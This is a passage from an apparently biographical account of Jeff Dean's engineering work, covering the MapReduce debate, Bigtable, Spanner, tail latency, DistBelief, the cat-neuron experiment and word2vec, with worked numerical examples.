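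The following year DeWitt and Stonebraker tested their case with Pavlo, Paulson and three other colleagues. For *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis*, they ran five tasks on 100 machines. Google's MapReduce wasn't available to outsiders, so they used Hadoop, a free system built on the same design, and compared it with Vertica and a commercial database they called DBMS-X. Averaged over the five tasks, DBMS-X was 3.2 times faster than Hadoop, and Vertica was 2.3 times faster than DBMS-X.

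The gap was widest for a join, which combines two tables. This one combined a single week of visits from a website log with a list of page rankings. The two databases had sorted the log by date, so they could read just that week's visits, and they finished in 32 and 85 seconds on 100 machines. Hadoop read the entire log and took over 1,400 seconds.

Hadoop did better in other respects. It loaded data up to three times faster than Vertica and almost 20 times faster than DBMS-X, and it was much easier to install. It also beat both databases at counting the links to each web page, the kind of job Google had designed MapReduce for. Vertica couldn't run the custom code this required, and a bug in DBMS-X forced the researchers to keep the pages outside the database.

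### Dean and Ghemawat's reply

Dean and Ghemawat replied in another article called *MapReduce*, published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in January 2010. They argued that the benchmark had mostly measured weaknesses in Hadoop and in how the researchers had used it.

They wrote that MapReduce doesn't have to read everything, because its input can come from an indexed database or from only some of the available files. Most logging systems regularly start a new file and put the date in its name, so a programmer interested in one week can choose that week's files. They held that the mistake of assuming MapReduce must read everything affected three of the five tasks. They also objected to the researchers' use of plain text to store Hadoop's data. Reading one record took 1,731 nanoseconds in that format and 20 in Protocol Buffers, the compact format that Google used. For many of the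 tasks, loading the data into a database took five to 50 times as long as analysing it with Hadoop.

Loading time can decide which system is faster overall. Suppose an analysis takes an hour with MapReduce, and a database does it 3.2 times faster but first needs five hours to load the data. The database is ahead from the eighth analysis onwards, or from the 73rd if loading takes 50 hours. Google built its search index from files that it read once or twice and then threw away.

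Text formats explain less of the gap. In the join task, according to Pavlo and colleagues, Hadoop spent about 300 seconds interpreting its records, so it would have taken more than 1,100 seconds even if interpreting them took no time. Choosing files by date would have helped far more. But neither change explains the databases' lead in the pattern search, where every system had to read every record. In *MapReduce and Parallel DBMSs*, which the critics published in the same month as the reply, the databases were still about twice as fast on that task after experts had spent months tuning all three systems. Dean and Ghemawat could have shown how much of the gap was due to Hadoop by running the five tasks on Google's own system, but their article has no such results.

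Dean and Ghemawat agreed with their critics that schemas help several programs share data, but Google already had a form of them. Its programmers defined the fields of a Protocol Buffers record separately, and a compiler turned that definition into code for reading and writing the data. Dean and Ghemawat also accepted that the shuffle could create too many small files, but they defended saving the map output. If map workers sent it directly to the reduce workers without saving it, the loss of one reduce worker would force every map task to run again.

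The charge that MapReduce wasn't new is true of its parts. In 2004, Dean and Ghemawat described it as a simplification of earlier models and said their main advance was a version that ran on thousands of machines and kept working when some of them failed. But none of the 18 works they cited was about parallel databases, and a reader of DBMS2 thought this omission had helped provoke the dispute.

Each side was right about the scale its own users needed. Pavlo and colleagues doubted that many people needed 1,000 machines, since eBay kept 2.4 petabytes in a database on 72. Google was processing more than eight times that amount every day, and by 2010 it had over a dozen data sets larger than a petabyte. Pavlo and colleagues also reported only runs in which every machine worked, so their benchmark couldn't measure MapReduce's main advantage, its ability to keep going when machines failed.

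By then the critics had softened their position and recommended MapReduce for preparing raw data and for one-off analyses, and databases for data that people query repeatedly. They also attributed the differences in speed to implementation choices rather than to any fundamental difference between the two models, which is close to what Dean and Ghemawat had argued.

### Hadoop, Spark and Google's own replacement

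Google published the design of MapReduce but never released its code as open source, although ITPro Today's *Google dumps MapReduce in favor of new hyper scale analytics system* reports that it did. Most other companies therefore encountered the idea through Hadoop, which Yahoo and the non-profit Apache Software Foundation developed in a different programming language. Hadoop's file system was also based heavily on Google's, according to The Paper Trail's *The Google File System* (2008). Facebook built a large data warehouse with Hadoop, and some other users had hundreds of terabytes of data.

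Hadoop's users soon added some of the features that the database researchers had said MapReduce lacked. Hive, developed at Facebook, let people write queries in a language like SQL and turned them into MapReduce jobs.

Spark, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began in 2009, addressed a different weakness of MapReduce. A MapReduce job writes its results to disk and the next job has to read them back, which is slow for methods that go over the same data many times, such as training a neural network. Spark keeps data in memory between steps where it can. It also records how it produced each piece of data, so after a failure it can recompute only what was lost, much as MapReduce repeats a lost task. Spark later added support for SQL as well, and the developers of both Hive and Spark SQL cited *A Comparison of Approaches to Large-Scale Data Analysis*.

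Google had the same difficulty with long chains of jobs. It built Flume, also called FlumeJava, which lets a programmer describe the whole chain and then works out an efficient way to run it, merging steps where possible. Craig Chambers, Dean's former doctoral supervisor, is listed first on Google's 2010 paper about Flume, and the approach resembles the whole-program compilers that Dean had studied under him. Flume at first ran its plans as MapReduce jobs, so engineers stopped writing map and reduce functions by hand before MapReduce itself went out of use. Another system, MillWheel, processed data as it arrived.

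On 25 June 2014 Google announced Cloud Dataflow, a service that made this technology available to paying customers. DeMichillie (2014), in *Cloud Platform at Google I/O*, called it a successor to MapReduce, based on Flume and MillWheel. Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, told the audience that "we don't really use MapReduce anymore". BigDATAwire (2014) quoted him more fully as saying that MapReduce was great for simple jobs but too cumbersome for pipelines, or chains of processing steps. ITPro Today reported instead that MapReduce had become too cumbersome at a few petabytes, which can't be right, since Google had run 20 petabytes a day through it six years earlier.

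Hölzle was promoting a new product, and "don't really use" could mean that some old programs were still running. But his colleague Brian Goldfarb gave SiliconANGLE (2014) the same explanation, and Google's *Sneak peek* (2014) says Dataflow's programming model evolved from MapReduce through Flume and MillWheel.

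## Bigtable and Spanner: storing data across data centres, 2004 to 2013

MapReduce suits jobs that read whole files and write new ones. Many of Google's products also had to look up or change single records quickly, in tables far too large for one machine. In 2004 Dean, Ghemawat and their colleagues began work on Bigtable, a storage system for such tables. *Bigtable* (Chang, Dean and colleagues, 2006) reports that they spent about seven person-years on it before it went into production in April 2005.

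The Bigtable paper lists its nine authors in two alphabetical groups, with Dean and Ghemawat among the five in the first. The grouping may mean those five did most of the work, but it doesn't show how they divided it.

### A table sorted by row

Chang and colleagues define a Bigtable as a sorted map, a collection that returns a value for each key and keeps the keys in order. The key has three parts:

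(row: string, column: string, time: int64) → string

The row and column are text, the time is a 64-bit whole number, and the value is a run of bytes that Bigtable stores without interpreting. The paper's main example is a table of web pages with one row per page. The row for CNN's home page looks like this, where t3, t5 and t6 are the times at which Google fetched the page:

| Row | Column | Time | Value |
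|---|---|---|---|
| com.cnn.www | contents: | t6 | The newest copy of the page |
| com.cnn.www | contents: | t5 | An older copy |
| com.cnn.www | contents: | t3 | The oldest copy |
| com.cnn.www | anchor:cnnsi.com | One version | The text of Sports Illustrated's link to the page |
| com.cnn.www | anchor:my.look.ca | One version | The text of another site's link to it |

The part of a column's name before the colon is its family. Programmers must create a family before they use it, and a table should have at most a few hundred families. They can write anything after the colon, so a page with a million incoming links can have a column for each one. A page without incoming links uses no space for these columns.

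The row names are web addresses with the parts of the site's name in reverse order, which groups pages from the same organisation together. Four ordinary addresses would sort as maps.google.com, money.cnn.com, news.google.com and www.cnn.com, with Google and CNN alternating. Reversed, they sort as com.cnn.money, com.cnn.www, com.google.maps and com.google.news. A program that analyses one organisation's pages can then read a single stretch of the table. Neighbouring pages also share menus and other text, so they compress well. In one experiment the pages shrank to a tenth of their size, while the common program Gzip typically shrinks web pages to a third or a quarter.

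### Tablets, and how a client finds one

Bigtable splits each table into tablets, each holding about 100 to 200 megabytes of consecutive rows. One server at a time handles each tablet, and a server typically handles between ten and a thousand. When a tablet grows too large, its server splits it in two. A master server assigns tablets to the other servers and moves them to balance the load.

A program that wants the row com.cnn.www must first find the right server. It can do so in three steps:

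1. It reads a small file that gives the location of the root tablet. The file is in Chubby, a separate Google service that keeps five copies of its data and works as long as a majority of them can communicate.
2. The root tablet gives the location of another tablet, which lists part of the table's contents.
3. That tablet gives the location of the one that holds com.cnn.www.

Three steps are enough to find a tablet even in a very large system. Each location takes about a kilobyte, so a 128-megabyte tablet can list 2^17, or about 131,000, others. Two levels of lists can cover 2^34 tablets, about 17 billion, which together hold 2^61 bytes, or about 2.3 million terabytes. Programs also store the locations they look up, so most requests go straight to the right server. Most programs never contact the master.

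Chubby also prevents two servers from handling the same tablet. Each server holds a lock on its own file in Chubby and stops work if it loses the lock. If a server seems to have failed, the master tries to take its lock. If the master succeeds, it deletes the file so the old server can't return to service. It then assigns that server's tablets to others. Because of this dependence, Bigtable stops working if Chubby is down for long. Across 14 clusters, problems with Chubby made some data unavailable for an average of 0.0047% of server hours.

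### One write and one read

Suppose Google's crawler finds a new link to CNN's home page and wants to add its text to the table.

1. The crawler sends the change to the server responsible for com.cnn.www, which checks that the crawler has permission to write.
2. The server adds the change to the end of its commit log, a file in the Google File System.
3. It then puts the change into the memtable, a sorted table in its own memory.
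4. When the memtable reaches a set size, the server saves it as a sorted file, called an SSTable, and starts an empty one.

If the server fails after step 2, it loses the memtable, but another server can rebuild it from the log. Each server writes a single log for all its tablets, which is fast but makes recovery harder. If 100 machines each took over one tablet, all 100 would have to read the whole log to find their own entries. So Bigtable first sorts the log by tablet, and several servers share the sorting.

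A later read of the same row has to combine the memtable with every SSTable that might hold some of the row's data. An index in memory gives the position of each block in a file, so the server needs at most one disk seek per file. Programmers can avoid many of those seeks with a Bloom filter, a compact summary that can rule out a file without opening it. The filter never rules out a file that holds the data, but the server sometimes still reads a file unnecessarily.

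Reads would slow down as files piled up, so the server regularly merges several into one, which Google calls compaction. Servers never change an SSTable after writing it, so deleting a value only adds a marker that hides it. A major compaction, which rewrites all of a tablet's files as one, later removes the value.

### The 2006 measurements

For the paper, Chang and colleagues tested Bigtable with up to 500 servers, reading and writing values of 1,000 bytes.

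| Operation | Per second, one server | Per second and server, 500 servers | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random reads from files | 1,212 | 241 | 99 times |
| Random reads from memory | 10,811 | 6,250 | 289 times |
| Random writes | 8,850 | 2,000 | 113 times |
| Sequential reads | 4,425 | 2,469 | 279 times |
| Scans of consecutive rows | 15,385 | 7,843 | 255 times |

Random reads from files scaled worst because the server had to fetch a 64-kilobyte block over the network for each 1,000-byte value. With 500 servers, this traffic filled the shared network links. Programs with many such reads usually used 8-kilobyte blocks instead. The other losses came mostly from uneven load, since the machines were also running unrelated jobs. The researchers didn't test any other database, so the figures don't show whether Bigtable was faster than its rivals.

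By August 2006, more than sixty Google projects relied on Bigtable, and the company had 388 Bigtable clusters with about 24,500 servers. The largest table in the Bigtable paper's sample held 800 terabytes of crawl data in about a trillion cells. Fourteen busy clusters together handled more than 1.2 million requests a second. Dean reports that in 2023 Bigtable handled more than 6 billion requests a second at peak and stored over 10 exabytes of data. The 2023 request rate is about 5,000 times the earlier one, but real growth was smaller because the earlier figure leaves out most of the clusters.

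### The missing transactions

Bigtable guaranteed that a change to one row would happen completely or not at all, but it made no such guarantee for changes to several rows. Suppose one table lists users by number and another lists them by email address, so that programs can search either way. When a user's email address changes, a program has to update both tables. If it crashes between the two updates, the tables no longer match.

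Databases prevent this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The Bigtable team had planned to offer them but dropped the idea because nobody had an immediate use for them. In 2006 the team still thought most programs needed only single-row transactions, and it counted the experience among its lessons about not adding features too early.

Six years later, however, Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012) reported in *Spanner* "frequent complaints" about Bigtable's lack of transactions across rows. At least 300 applications at Google, including Gmail and Calendar, used Megastore, a layer on top of Bigtable that offered more database features and kept data synchronised across data centres. They used it despite its slow writes, which could fall to a few per second for one group of data. Google had also built the Percolator system, partly to provide the missing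 transactions.

Spanner, a new database, was Google's broader answer. Its developers held that programmers should have transactions and deal with slow ones as they arise, "rather than always coding around the lack of transactions". The Spanner paper cited a later version of the Bigtable paper among the works that had called general transactions across machines too demanding. Four people, including Dean and Ghemawat, co-wrote both papers, so they were partly correcting themselves.

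Spanner also had tables with defined fields and a query language based on SQL. Database researchers had criticised MapReduce for lacking both. Corbett and colleagues agreed with Pavlo and colleagues that databases and systems like Google's were converging. Spanner's design had taken Corbett's team more than five years, partly because they were slow to realise that it should be a full database.

Dean describes his part in Spanner as "design and implementation", the same phrase he uses for Bigtable. The Spanner paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically, so his place as second author doesn't show that he had a leading role.

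### Copies that agree

Spanner keeps copies of each piece of data in several data centres and uses Paxos, a method by which machines agree on a sequence of changes even if some of them fail. One copy acts as leader and proposes each change, which becomes final once a majority has recorded it. With five copies, three are enough, so the database survives the loss of any two. Any two groups of three share at least one copy, so a new leader can always recover the changes the old one completed.

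Corbett and colleagues tested this by shutting down one of five groups of servers. When the group contained no leaders, the rate of reads didn't change. When it contained all the leaders and they had no warning, reads fell almost to zero and recovered over about ten seconds, the length of a leader's term before it must be renewed. With a warning, the leaders could hand over first, and the rate dropped by only 3 to 4%.

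A transaction that touches several Paxos groups also needs two-phase commit. Each group first locks the data and records that it is ready, and then a coordinating group signals them all to commit. In older systems, a coordinator that crashed between the two phases could leave the other participants waiting. Spanner's coordinator is a Paxos group, so another machine in the group can take over.

### Clocks that report an interval

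Spanner gives every transaction a timestamp, so a program can read the whole database as it was at one moment without blocking new writes. The timestamps must match the real order of events, but clocks on different machines never agree exactly.

For example, suppose someone blocks an acquaintance on a website and then posts a private message. The block goes to a server whose clock is 2 milliseconds fast, and the message goes to one whose clock is 3 milliseconds slow. The block happens at a true time of 100 milliseconds and gets the timestamp 102. The message follows at 101 but gets the timestamp 98. A program that reads the database as of time 100 finds the message but not the block, and may show the message to the blocked acquaintance.

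Google's solution, TrueTime, returns an interval that is guaranteed to contain the true time. Each data centre has several time servers, most with GPS receivers and the rest with atomic clocks, because the two kinds fail for different reasons. The clocks on all other machines are checked against several of these servers every 30 seconds. Between checks, TrueTime allows for a possible drift of 200 microseconds a second, which reaches 6 milliseconds after 30 seconds. Communication delay adds about 1 millisecond, so the uncertainty, defined as half the interval's width, rises from about 1 to 7 milliseconds and drops back at the next check.

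Spanner follows two rules. It gives a transaction a timestamp no earlier than the latest end of the current interval, and it hides the result until that timestamp has certainly passed. With the same two servers and an uncertainty of 4 milliseconds, this happens:

- At a true time of 100, the first server's clock reads 102 and TrueTime returns the interval from 98 to 106. The block gets the timestamp 106.
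- The server waits until the earliest end of its interval has passed 106, which happens just after a true time of 108. Only then does the user learn that the block has succeeded.
- The message reaches the second server at 109. Its clock reads 106, the interval runs from 102 to 110, and the message gets 110.

The timestamps are now in the right order, at a cost of 8 milliseconds, or twice the uncertainty. The same argument works for any two transactions when the first finishes before the second starts:

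first timestamp < true time the first finishes < true time the second starts ≤ second timestamp

The waiting rule ensures the first inequality, and the choice of the latest possible time ensures the last.

The wait usually overlaps with messages that Paxos already has to send. In a test with a single copy of the data, the wait added about 5 milliseconds. Google's advertising database, F1, was the first system to use Spanner and kept five copies of its data, split between the east and west coasts of the United States. Over one day, its transactions took an average of 72 milliseconds if they involved one site and 103 if they involved several, so distance and waiting for locks probably caused much more of the delay than clocks did. Reads averaged 8.7 milliseconds and outnumbered writes by about 340 to one.

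In return, Spanner moved F1's data between machines automatically. With the old database, the F1 team had split customers among machines by hand, and the last time they redid the split, it took more than two years.

The guarantee fails if a clock drifts faster than TrueTime assumes. Corbett and colleagues accepted this risk because faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks in Google's records. They credited much of TrueTime to Google's hardware group, naming Luiz Barroso and Bob Felderman.

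### The Tail at Scale

Barroso and Dean described another problem of large clusters in *The Tail at Scale*, an article published in February 2013. The "tail" is the small share of requests that take much longer than the rest. As with the in-memory search index, a request that needs more servers is more likely to be delayed. If each of 100 servers is slow 1% of the time, 63% of requests that need all of them are slow. Even if only one in 10,000 responses from each server is slow, 18% of requests that need 2,000 servers are slow.

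In one Google service, a single server answered within 10 milliseconds in 99% of cases, but when all the servers had to answer, the equivalent time was 140 milliseconds. Waiting for the last 5% of the servers accounted for half of that. The delays had many causes, including other programs on the same machine and maintenance work such as Bigtable's compactions. Dean and Barroso thought it impossible to remove them all and proposed that software work around slow machines, as it already did with broken ones.

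Their simplest method is the hedged request. A program sends a request to one copy of the data and, if no answer arrives within a short time, sends the same request to another copy and uses whichever answer comes first. If the program waits to send the second request until 95% of requests would normally have finished, it sends only about 5% more requests overall. MapReduce's backup tasks work on the same principle, but over minutes instead of milliseconds.

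Dean and Barroso tested hedging on a Bigtable, with each read fetching 1,000 values spread over 100 servers. Without hedging, the slowest 0.1% of reads took at least 1,800 milliseconds. Sending a second request when the first went unanswered for 10 milliseconds cut that to 74 milliseconds and increased the number of requests by 2%.

In a variant called the tied request, a program sends the same request to two servers and tells each about the other. The server that starts first cancels the other's copy. With tied requests, 99.9% of small reads from Bigtable's files finished within 61 milliseconds, down from 98. When the cluster was also running a large sorting job, the time fell from 159 to 108 milliseconds, close to the 98 for a quiet cluster without tied requests. Google could therefore run both kinds of work on the same machines and buy fewer of them.

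Neither method helps when the same cause slows every copy. Duplicate requests are also dangerous if the request is faulty, like the "queries of death" that had crashed Google's search servers. To guard against these, Google first sent each query to one or two servers, and to the thousands of others only if those didn't crash.

### Descendants, and what Google runs today

Google published the designs of Bigtable and Spanner, and other programmers built their own versions. *Twenty years of Bigtable* (Baltieri, Beran and colleagues, 2026) names two free databases, HBase and Cassandra, as inspired by Bigtable. HBase is the closer copy. Cassandra also belongs to a family of databases modelled on Amazon's Dynamo (*Doing Redundant Work to Speed Up Distributed Queries*, 2012). According to a later note in that article, Cassandra had adopted Dean's duplicate requests by October 2013, under the name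 "speculative retry". Spanner's best-known descendant is CockroachDB, which former Google engineers designed to run without atomic clocks.

Dean also helped write LevelDB, a small database that works much like a single Bigtable tablet. Google released it as open source and uses it in the Chrome browser.

The ACM's operating-systems group added the Bigtable paper to its Hall of Fame in 2016 (Kestelyn and Brukman, 2016). Dean lists the same honour for the Spanner paper in 2022 and for *The Tail at Scale* in 2025.

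Unlike MapReduce, both databases are still central to Google. According to Google Cloud, the division that sells computing services, Bigtable serves Search, Ads, Drive, Maps and YouTube. In April 2024 the division put Bigtable's peak at 7 billion requests a second. *Improving Bigtable single-row read throughput by 70%* (Suttle and Dinnyes, 2025) gave a sustained rate of more than 5 billion requests a second. It repeated the figure of over 10 exabytes of data from two years earlier, so the actual amount is probably higher. Spanner serves hundreds of projects inside the company.

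Google also sells both as cloud services, and Bigtable's outside customers include Spotify and Shopify. *New Bigtable in-memory tier for sub-millisecond read latency* (Gething and Kadambi, May 2026) describes an option that keeps data in memory and handles up to 120,000 requests a second for a single row. This addresses a weakness of the 2006 design, in which all requests for a popular row went to one server. Customers can now run Spanner outside Google's data centres, on their own machines or in another company's cloud, using Spanner Omni, which Google Cloud introduced in April 2026.

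## Google Brain and the first large neural networks, 2011 to 2014

Dean first split the training of a neural network across many processors in 1990, nine years before he joined Google. He had come across neural networks in a course on parallel computing, and he needed an honours thesis to graduate. Vipin Kumar supervised the thesis, according to the University of Minnesota's *Silicon Valley ‘Rock Star’ and CS&E Alumnus Jeff Dean Makes Cover*. Dean wrote the program in C for a hypercube computer with 32 processors, each linked directly to five others.

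He told Patel that he compared two ways of dividing the work. In the first, now called data parallelism, every processor held a full copy of the network and trained it on its own share of the examples. In the second, now called model parallelism, each processor held part of the network, and the examples passed from one processor to the next. According to Synced's *Jeff Dean’s 1990 Senior Thesis Is Better Than Yours* (2018), data parallelism gave larger speed-ups as Dean increased the size of the network and the amount of data.

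Other researchers were working on the same problem with bigger machines. Zhang, McKenna and colleagues had already trained networks on about 65,000 very simple processors, and described the work in *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (1989).

Dean had expected 32 processors to be enough for "really awesome neural nets", but he told Patel that the networks needed about a million times more computing power before they worked on real problems. If chips double in speed every 18 months, they become about 10,000 times faster in 20 years. The rest had to come from using many more chips at once, which Dean had spent his first decade at Google learning to do.

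### The founding of Google Brain

In early 2011, Dean ran into Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was also working at Google, in one of the company's small kitchens. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Google Brain*, Ng told him about Project Marvin, an internal experiment with neural networks. Dean joined in his "20 percent time", the part of the week Google let engineers spend on projects they chose. He brought in Greg Corrado, a Google researcher, and Ng invited one of his graduate students, Quoc Le. The project began in Google X, the company's lab for long-shot ideas, and later moved into Google proper as Google Brain.

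Dean, Corrado and Ng founded Google Brain, according to History of Information. Ng had started Project Marvin before Dean knew of it. Some reports on Dean's departure in 2026 also call Le a co-founder. Le joined near the start and led the team's best-known early experiment, but he came as Ng's student, so "founding member" is probably more accurate.

Dean recruited others informally. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google a few years earlier, came back for lunch with his wife in 2012 and happened to sit next to the team. Dean told him he should think about neural networks, and Shazeer rejoined the company.

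### How DistBelief worked

Researchers who wanted to train networks quickly were starting to use graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that were made for drawing images and can do many calculations at once. A GPU then had less than 6 gigabytes of memory, and it lost much of its advantage if the network didn't fit. In the 2012 paper *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues described DistBelief, a system that instead used ordinary processors in Google's clusters. They had considered MapReduce but found it poorly suited to training.

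DistBelief combined the two methods from Dean's thesis:

1. It split one network over several machines, each of which held some of the units and their weights. A machine sent a unit's output to another machine only if a connection crossed between them.
2. It ran many copies of this split network, called replicas, and gave each its own portion of the training data.
3. A parameter server, itself spread over many machines, held the current weights. Each replica fetched them, processed a small batch of examples and calculated a gradient, which gives the slope of the error for every weight.
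4. The replica sent its gradient to the parameter server, which adjusted the weights immediately without waiting for the other replicas.

The speedup from splitting a network across machines depended on how densely its layers were connected. In a speech network with 42 million weights, every unit in one layer fed every unit in the next, so the machines had to exchange a lot of data. This network ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times its speed on one, and adding more slowed it down. In an image network with 1.7 billion weights, each unit took input from only a small patch of the layer below. That network ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, although each machine contributed only about 15% of what it could do alone.

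DistBelief's replicas worked asynchronously, without waiting for one another, so a failure held up only one replica. In synchronous training, every machine waits for the slowest one at each step, and a broken machine can stop the whole job.

### Stale updates

The drawback is that a replica often calculates its gradient from weights that other replicas have since changed. In the earlier example of a network with a single weight, an input of 2 and a right answer of 10, the best weight is 5. With a step size of 0.05, an update based on the current weight covers 40% of the remaining distance to 5.

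Now suppose that five replicas all fetch the weight when it is 3. Each one calculates that it should rise by 0.8, and the parameter server adds all five increases:

| Updates applied | Weight if each replica uses the current value | Weight if all use the old value of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 2 | 4.28 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 4.57 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 7.00 |

The third stale update moves the weight past its target of 5, and the fifth leaves it as far from 5 as it was at the start. A sixth would make the prediction worse than it was before training.

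Real replicas fetch weights at different moments, so their updates are seldom all this stale. Dean and colleagues also took two precautions. In their speech tests, they trained a single replica for about ten hours before starting the others. They then used Adagrad, an existing method that gives each weight its own step size:

step size = γ / √(sum of the squares of the weight's gradients so far)

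Here γ is a constant. A weight whose gradients have been 3 and 4 gets a step size of γ/5, while one whose gradients have been 0.3 and 0.4 gets 2γ, which is ten times larger. The step size therefore shrinks quickly for weights that receive large updates. Dean and colleagues conceded that there was "little theoretical grounding" for asynchronous training of neural networks, but it worked very well in their experiments.

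They also tried Sandblaster, a more orderly alternative in which a coordinator handed out small pieces of each large batch. Near the end of a batch, the coordinator used backup tasks, as MapReduce did. Sandblaster trained quickly with 2,000 replicas, but asynchronous training with Adagrad reached the target accuracy sooner for any fixed number of machines.

DistBelief trained the speech network to the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the time a GPU needed. The comparison did not account for hardware costs, since the researchers set one GPU against as many as 200 replicas of the network, each split over several machines. They also described their largest network as 30 times bigger than any in the literature, though the abstract on the conference's website gives the figure as 100 times. Dean later said the largest earlier networks had 10 to 50 million weights, which would make either figure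 defensible.

The paper's author list starts with Dean, Corrado, Rajat Monga and Kai Chen, followed by seven colleagues in alphabetical order and then Ng. The first four therefore probably did most of the work on the system, with Dean in the lead.

In the abstract for his talk *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning*, Dean (2015) wrote that dozens of Google groups used the team's software for speech, images, translation and predicting ad clicks. TensorFlow replaced DistBelief soon afterwards. In *Google DistBelief paper*, muratbuffalo (2017) judged that newer systems had long been faster than DistBelief, partly because it couldn't train across GPUs, but that the parameter server was "still going strong".

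### The cat neuron

One of the team's first experiments with DistBelief tested whether a network could learn to detect faces if nobody told it which pictures contained one. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels. Their network had nine layers and a billion connections. They trained five replicas of it, each split over 169 machines, for three days on a cluster of 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores.

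The network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into a set of features and then rebuilds an approximate copy of the image from them. Training reduced the difference between the original and the copy, plus a penalty for using many groups of features at once. To keep both low, the network had to learn patterns that recur in many images.

The researchers used labels only after training. They showed the network 37,000 images, of which 13,026 were faces, and recorded how strongly each neuron responded. For every neuron, they tried 20 thresholds, counting any response above the threshold as "face", and measured how often this was correct. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 simple filters scored 74%. In similar tests, the best neuron for cat faces scored 74.8% and the best for human bodies 76.7%.

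When the researchers removed every training image in which a standard program found a face, the score for faces fell to 72.5%. This is good evidence that the neuron had learned about faces from the videos. But the network did not label what it detected, and the researchers needed thousands of labelled pictures to pick out the right neuron. They also chose the neuron and its threshold using the same images they used for the score, so 81.7% is somewhat inflated. The filters' scores are somewhat inflated for the same reason.

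The team then trained the network further on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. As a control, they trained the same network on the labels alone:

| Accuracy on ImageNet | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, unlabelled images first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

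The 15.8% was a relative improvement of 70%, and random guessing would have scored less than 0.005%. But on the larger set, about two-thirds of the gain came from training a very large network on labelled images. Training it on unlabelled images beforehand added the remaining 2.2 percentage points. Those unlabelled images included ImageNet photographs as well as YouTube video frames, so how much the YouTube frames alone contributed isn't known.

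### The same result on three machines

Ng soon helped show that the experiment didn't require 16,000 cores. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) repeated it at Stanford with 12 GPUs in three machines, training a similar network with 1.8 billion weights in a couple of days. One of Ng's co-authors worked for the GPU maker Nvidia, and Le helped the team reproduce his own earlier results.

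Connecting the GPUs was the hard part. A GPU could calculate the gradient for one image in milliseconds, but sending a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary network took at least eight seconds. Coates and colleagues used a much faster type of network and split each image among the GPUs, so that all of them worked on the same batch, which also avoided updates calculated from outdated weights.

With 16 machines and 64 GPUs, they could train a network of 11.2 billion weights in about three days. It did worse than their smaller one:

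| Best neuron for | Google, 1 billion connections | Stanford, 1.8 billion weights | Stanford, 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The test images differed slightly, so small gaps between the two groups mean little. The drop from the smaller Stanford network to the larger one matters more because it shows that size alone wasn't enough to improve this kind of learning. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's machines at about $1 million and the cost of the GPU approach at about $20,000.

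AlexNet was a bigger challenge to Google's approach. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, trained the network entirely on labelled photographs and won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. The contest used only 1,000 categories, so its scores aren't comparable with Google's 15.8%. AlexNet ran on two GPUs in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house, according to TeamDay's *Hinton & Jeff Dean*. It made training on labelled data with GPUs standard for image networks for years.

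Google's experiment showed that a neuron could learn to respond selectively to faces or cats without labels, and that asynchronous training worked on a thousand machines, but it didn't show that a cluster of ordinary processors was the best tool or that training on unlabelled images was the best way to recognise objects. Learning without human labels later succeeded on a much larger scale in language models, which train by predicting the next word of a text.

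### Hiring Geoffrey Hinton

AlexNet's success led companies to compete for its creators. Baidu, the Chinese search company, offered Hinton $12 million, according to Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Hinton wondered whether he could get more. On a lawyer's advice, he formed a company, DNNresearch, with Krizhevsky and Sutskever and put it up for auction. Metz (2021), in *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*, places the auction at a casino hotel by Lake Tahoe in December 2012. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old start-up, bid by email. Google won and completed the purchase in March 2013. BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton* gives the price as $44 million for a company with three employees and no product.

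Google offered Hinton computing power as well as money. Peter Norvig, a Google research director, told MIT Technology Review that the company had asked Hinton whether he would like to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's". Dean's contribution was at least technical, since his team had built the system that made this offer possible. He and Hinton had also been working together since 2012, before the sale, and Hinton joined Google part-time.

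### word2vec

In 2013 Dean co-wrote two papers on word2vec, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, called vectors, that reflect how people use the words. Tomas Mikolov, a Google researcher, is the first author of both, and Dean is the last. The team used DistBelief in developing word2vec.

In one version, a very small network learns to predict the words that appear near a given word. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" provides pairs such as (sat, cat) and (sat, on). Each word starts with a random vector. Training adjusts the vectors to raise the scores of real pairs and lower the scores of random pairs. "Cat" and "dog" appear near many of the same words, so they end up with similar vectors.

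The direction from one word's vector to another's can also represent how the words differ in meaning. In a simplified example with one number for royalty and one for gender, man is (0, 0), woman (0, 1), king (1, 0) and queen (1, 1). King minus man plus woman gives (1, 1), which is queen. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers without such clear meanings, and the result is only close to the vector for "queen".

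Word2vec's main limitation is that it gives each word a single vector, so "bank" has the same one in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. Current language models still first turn pieces of text into vectors, but they learn these along with the rest of the network and then adjust them to the surrounding text. The second word2vec paper won a Test of Time award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

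### Distillation

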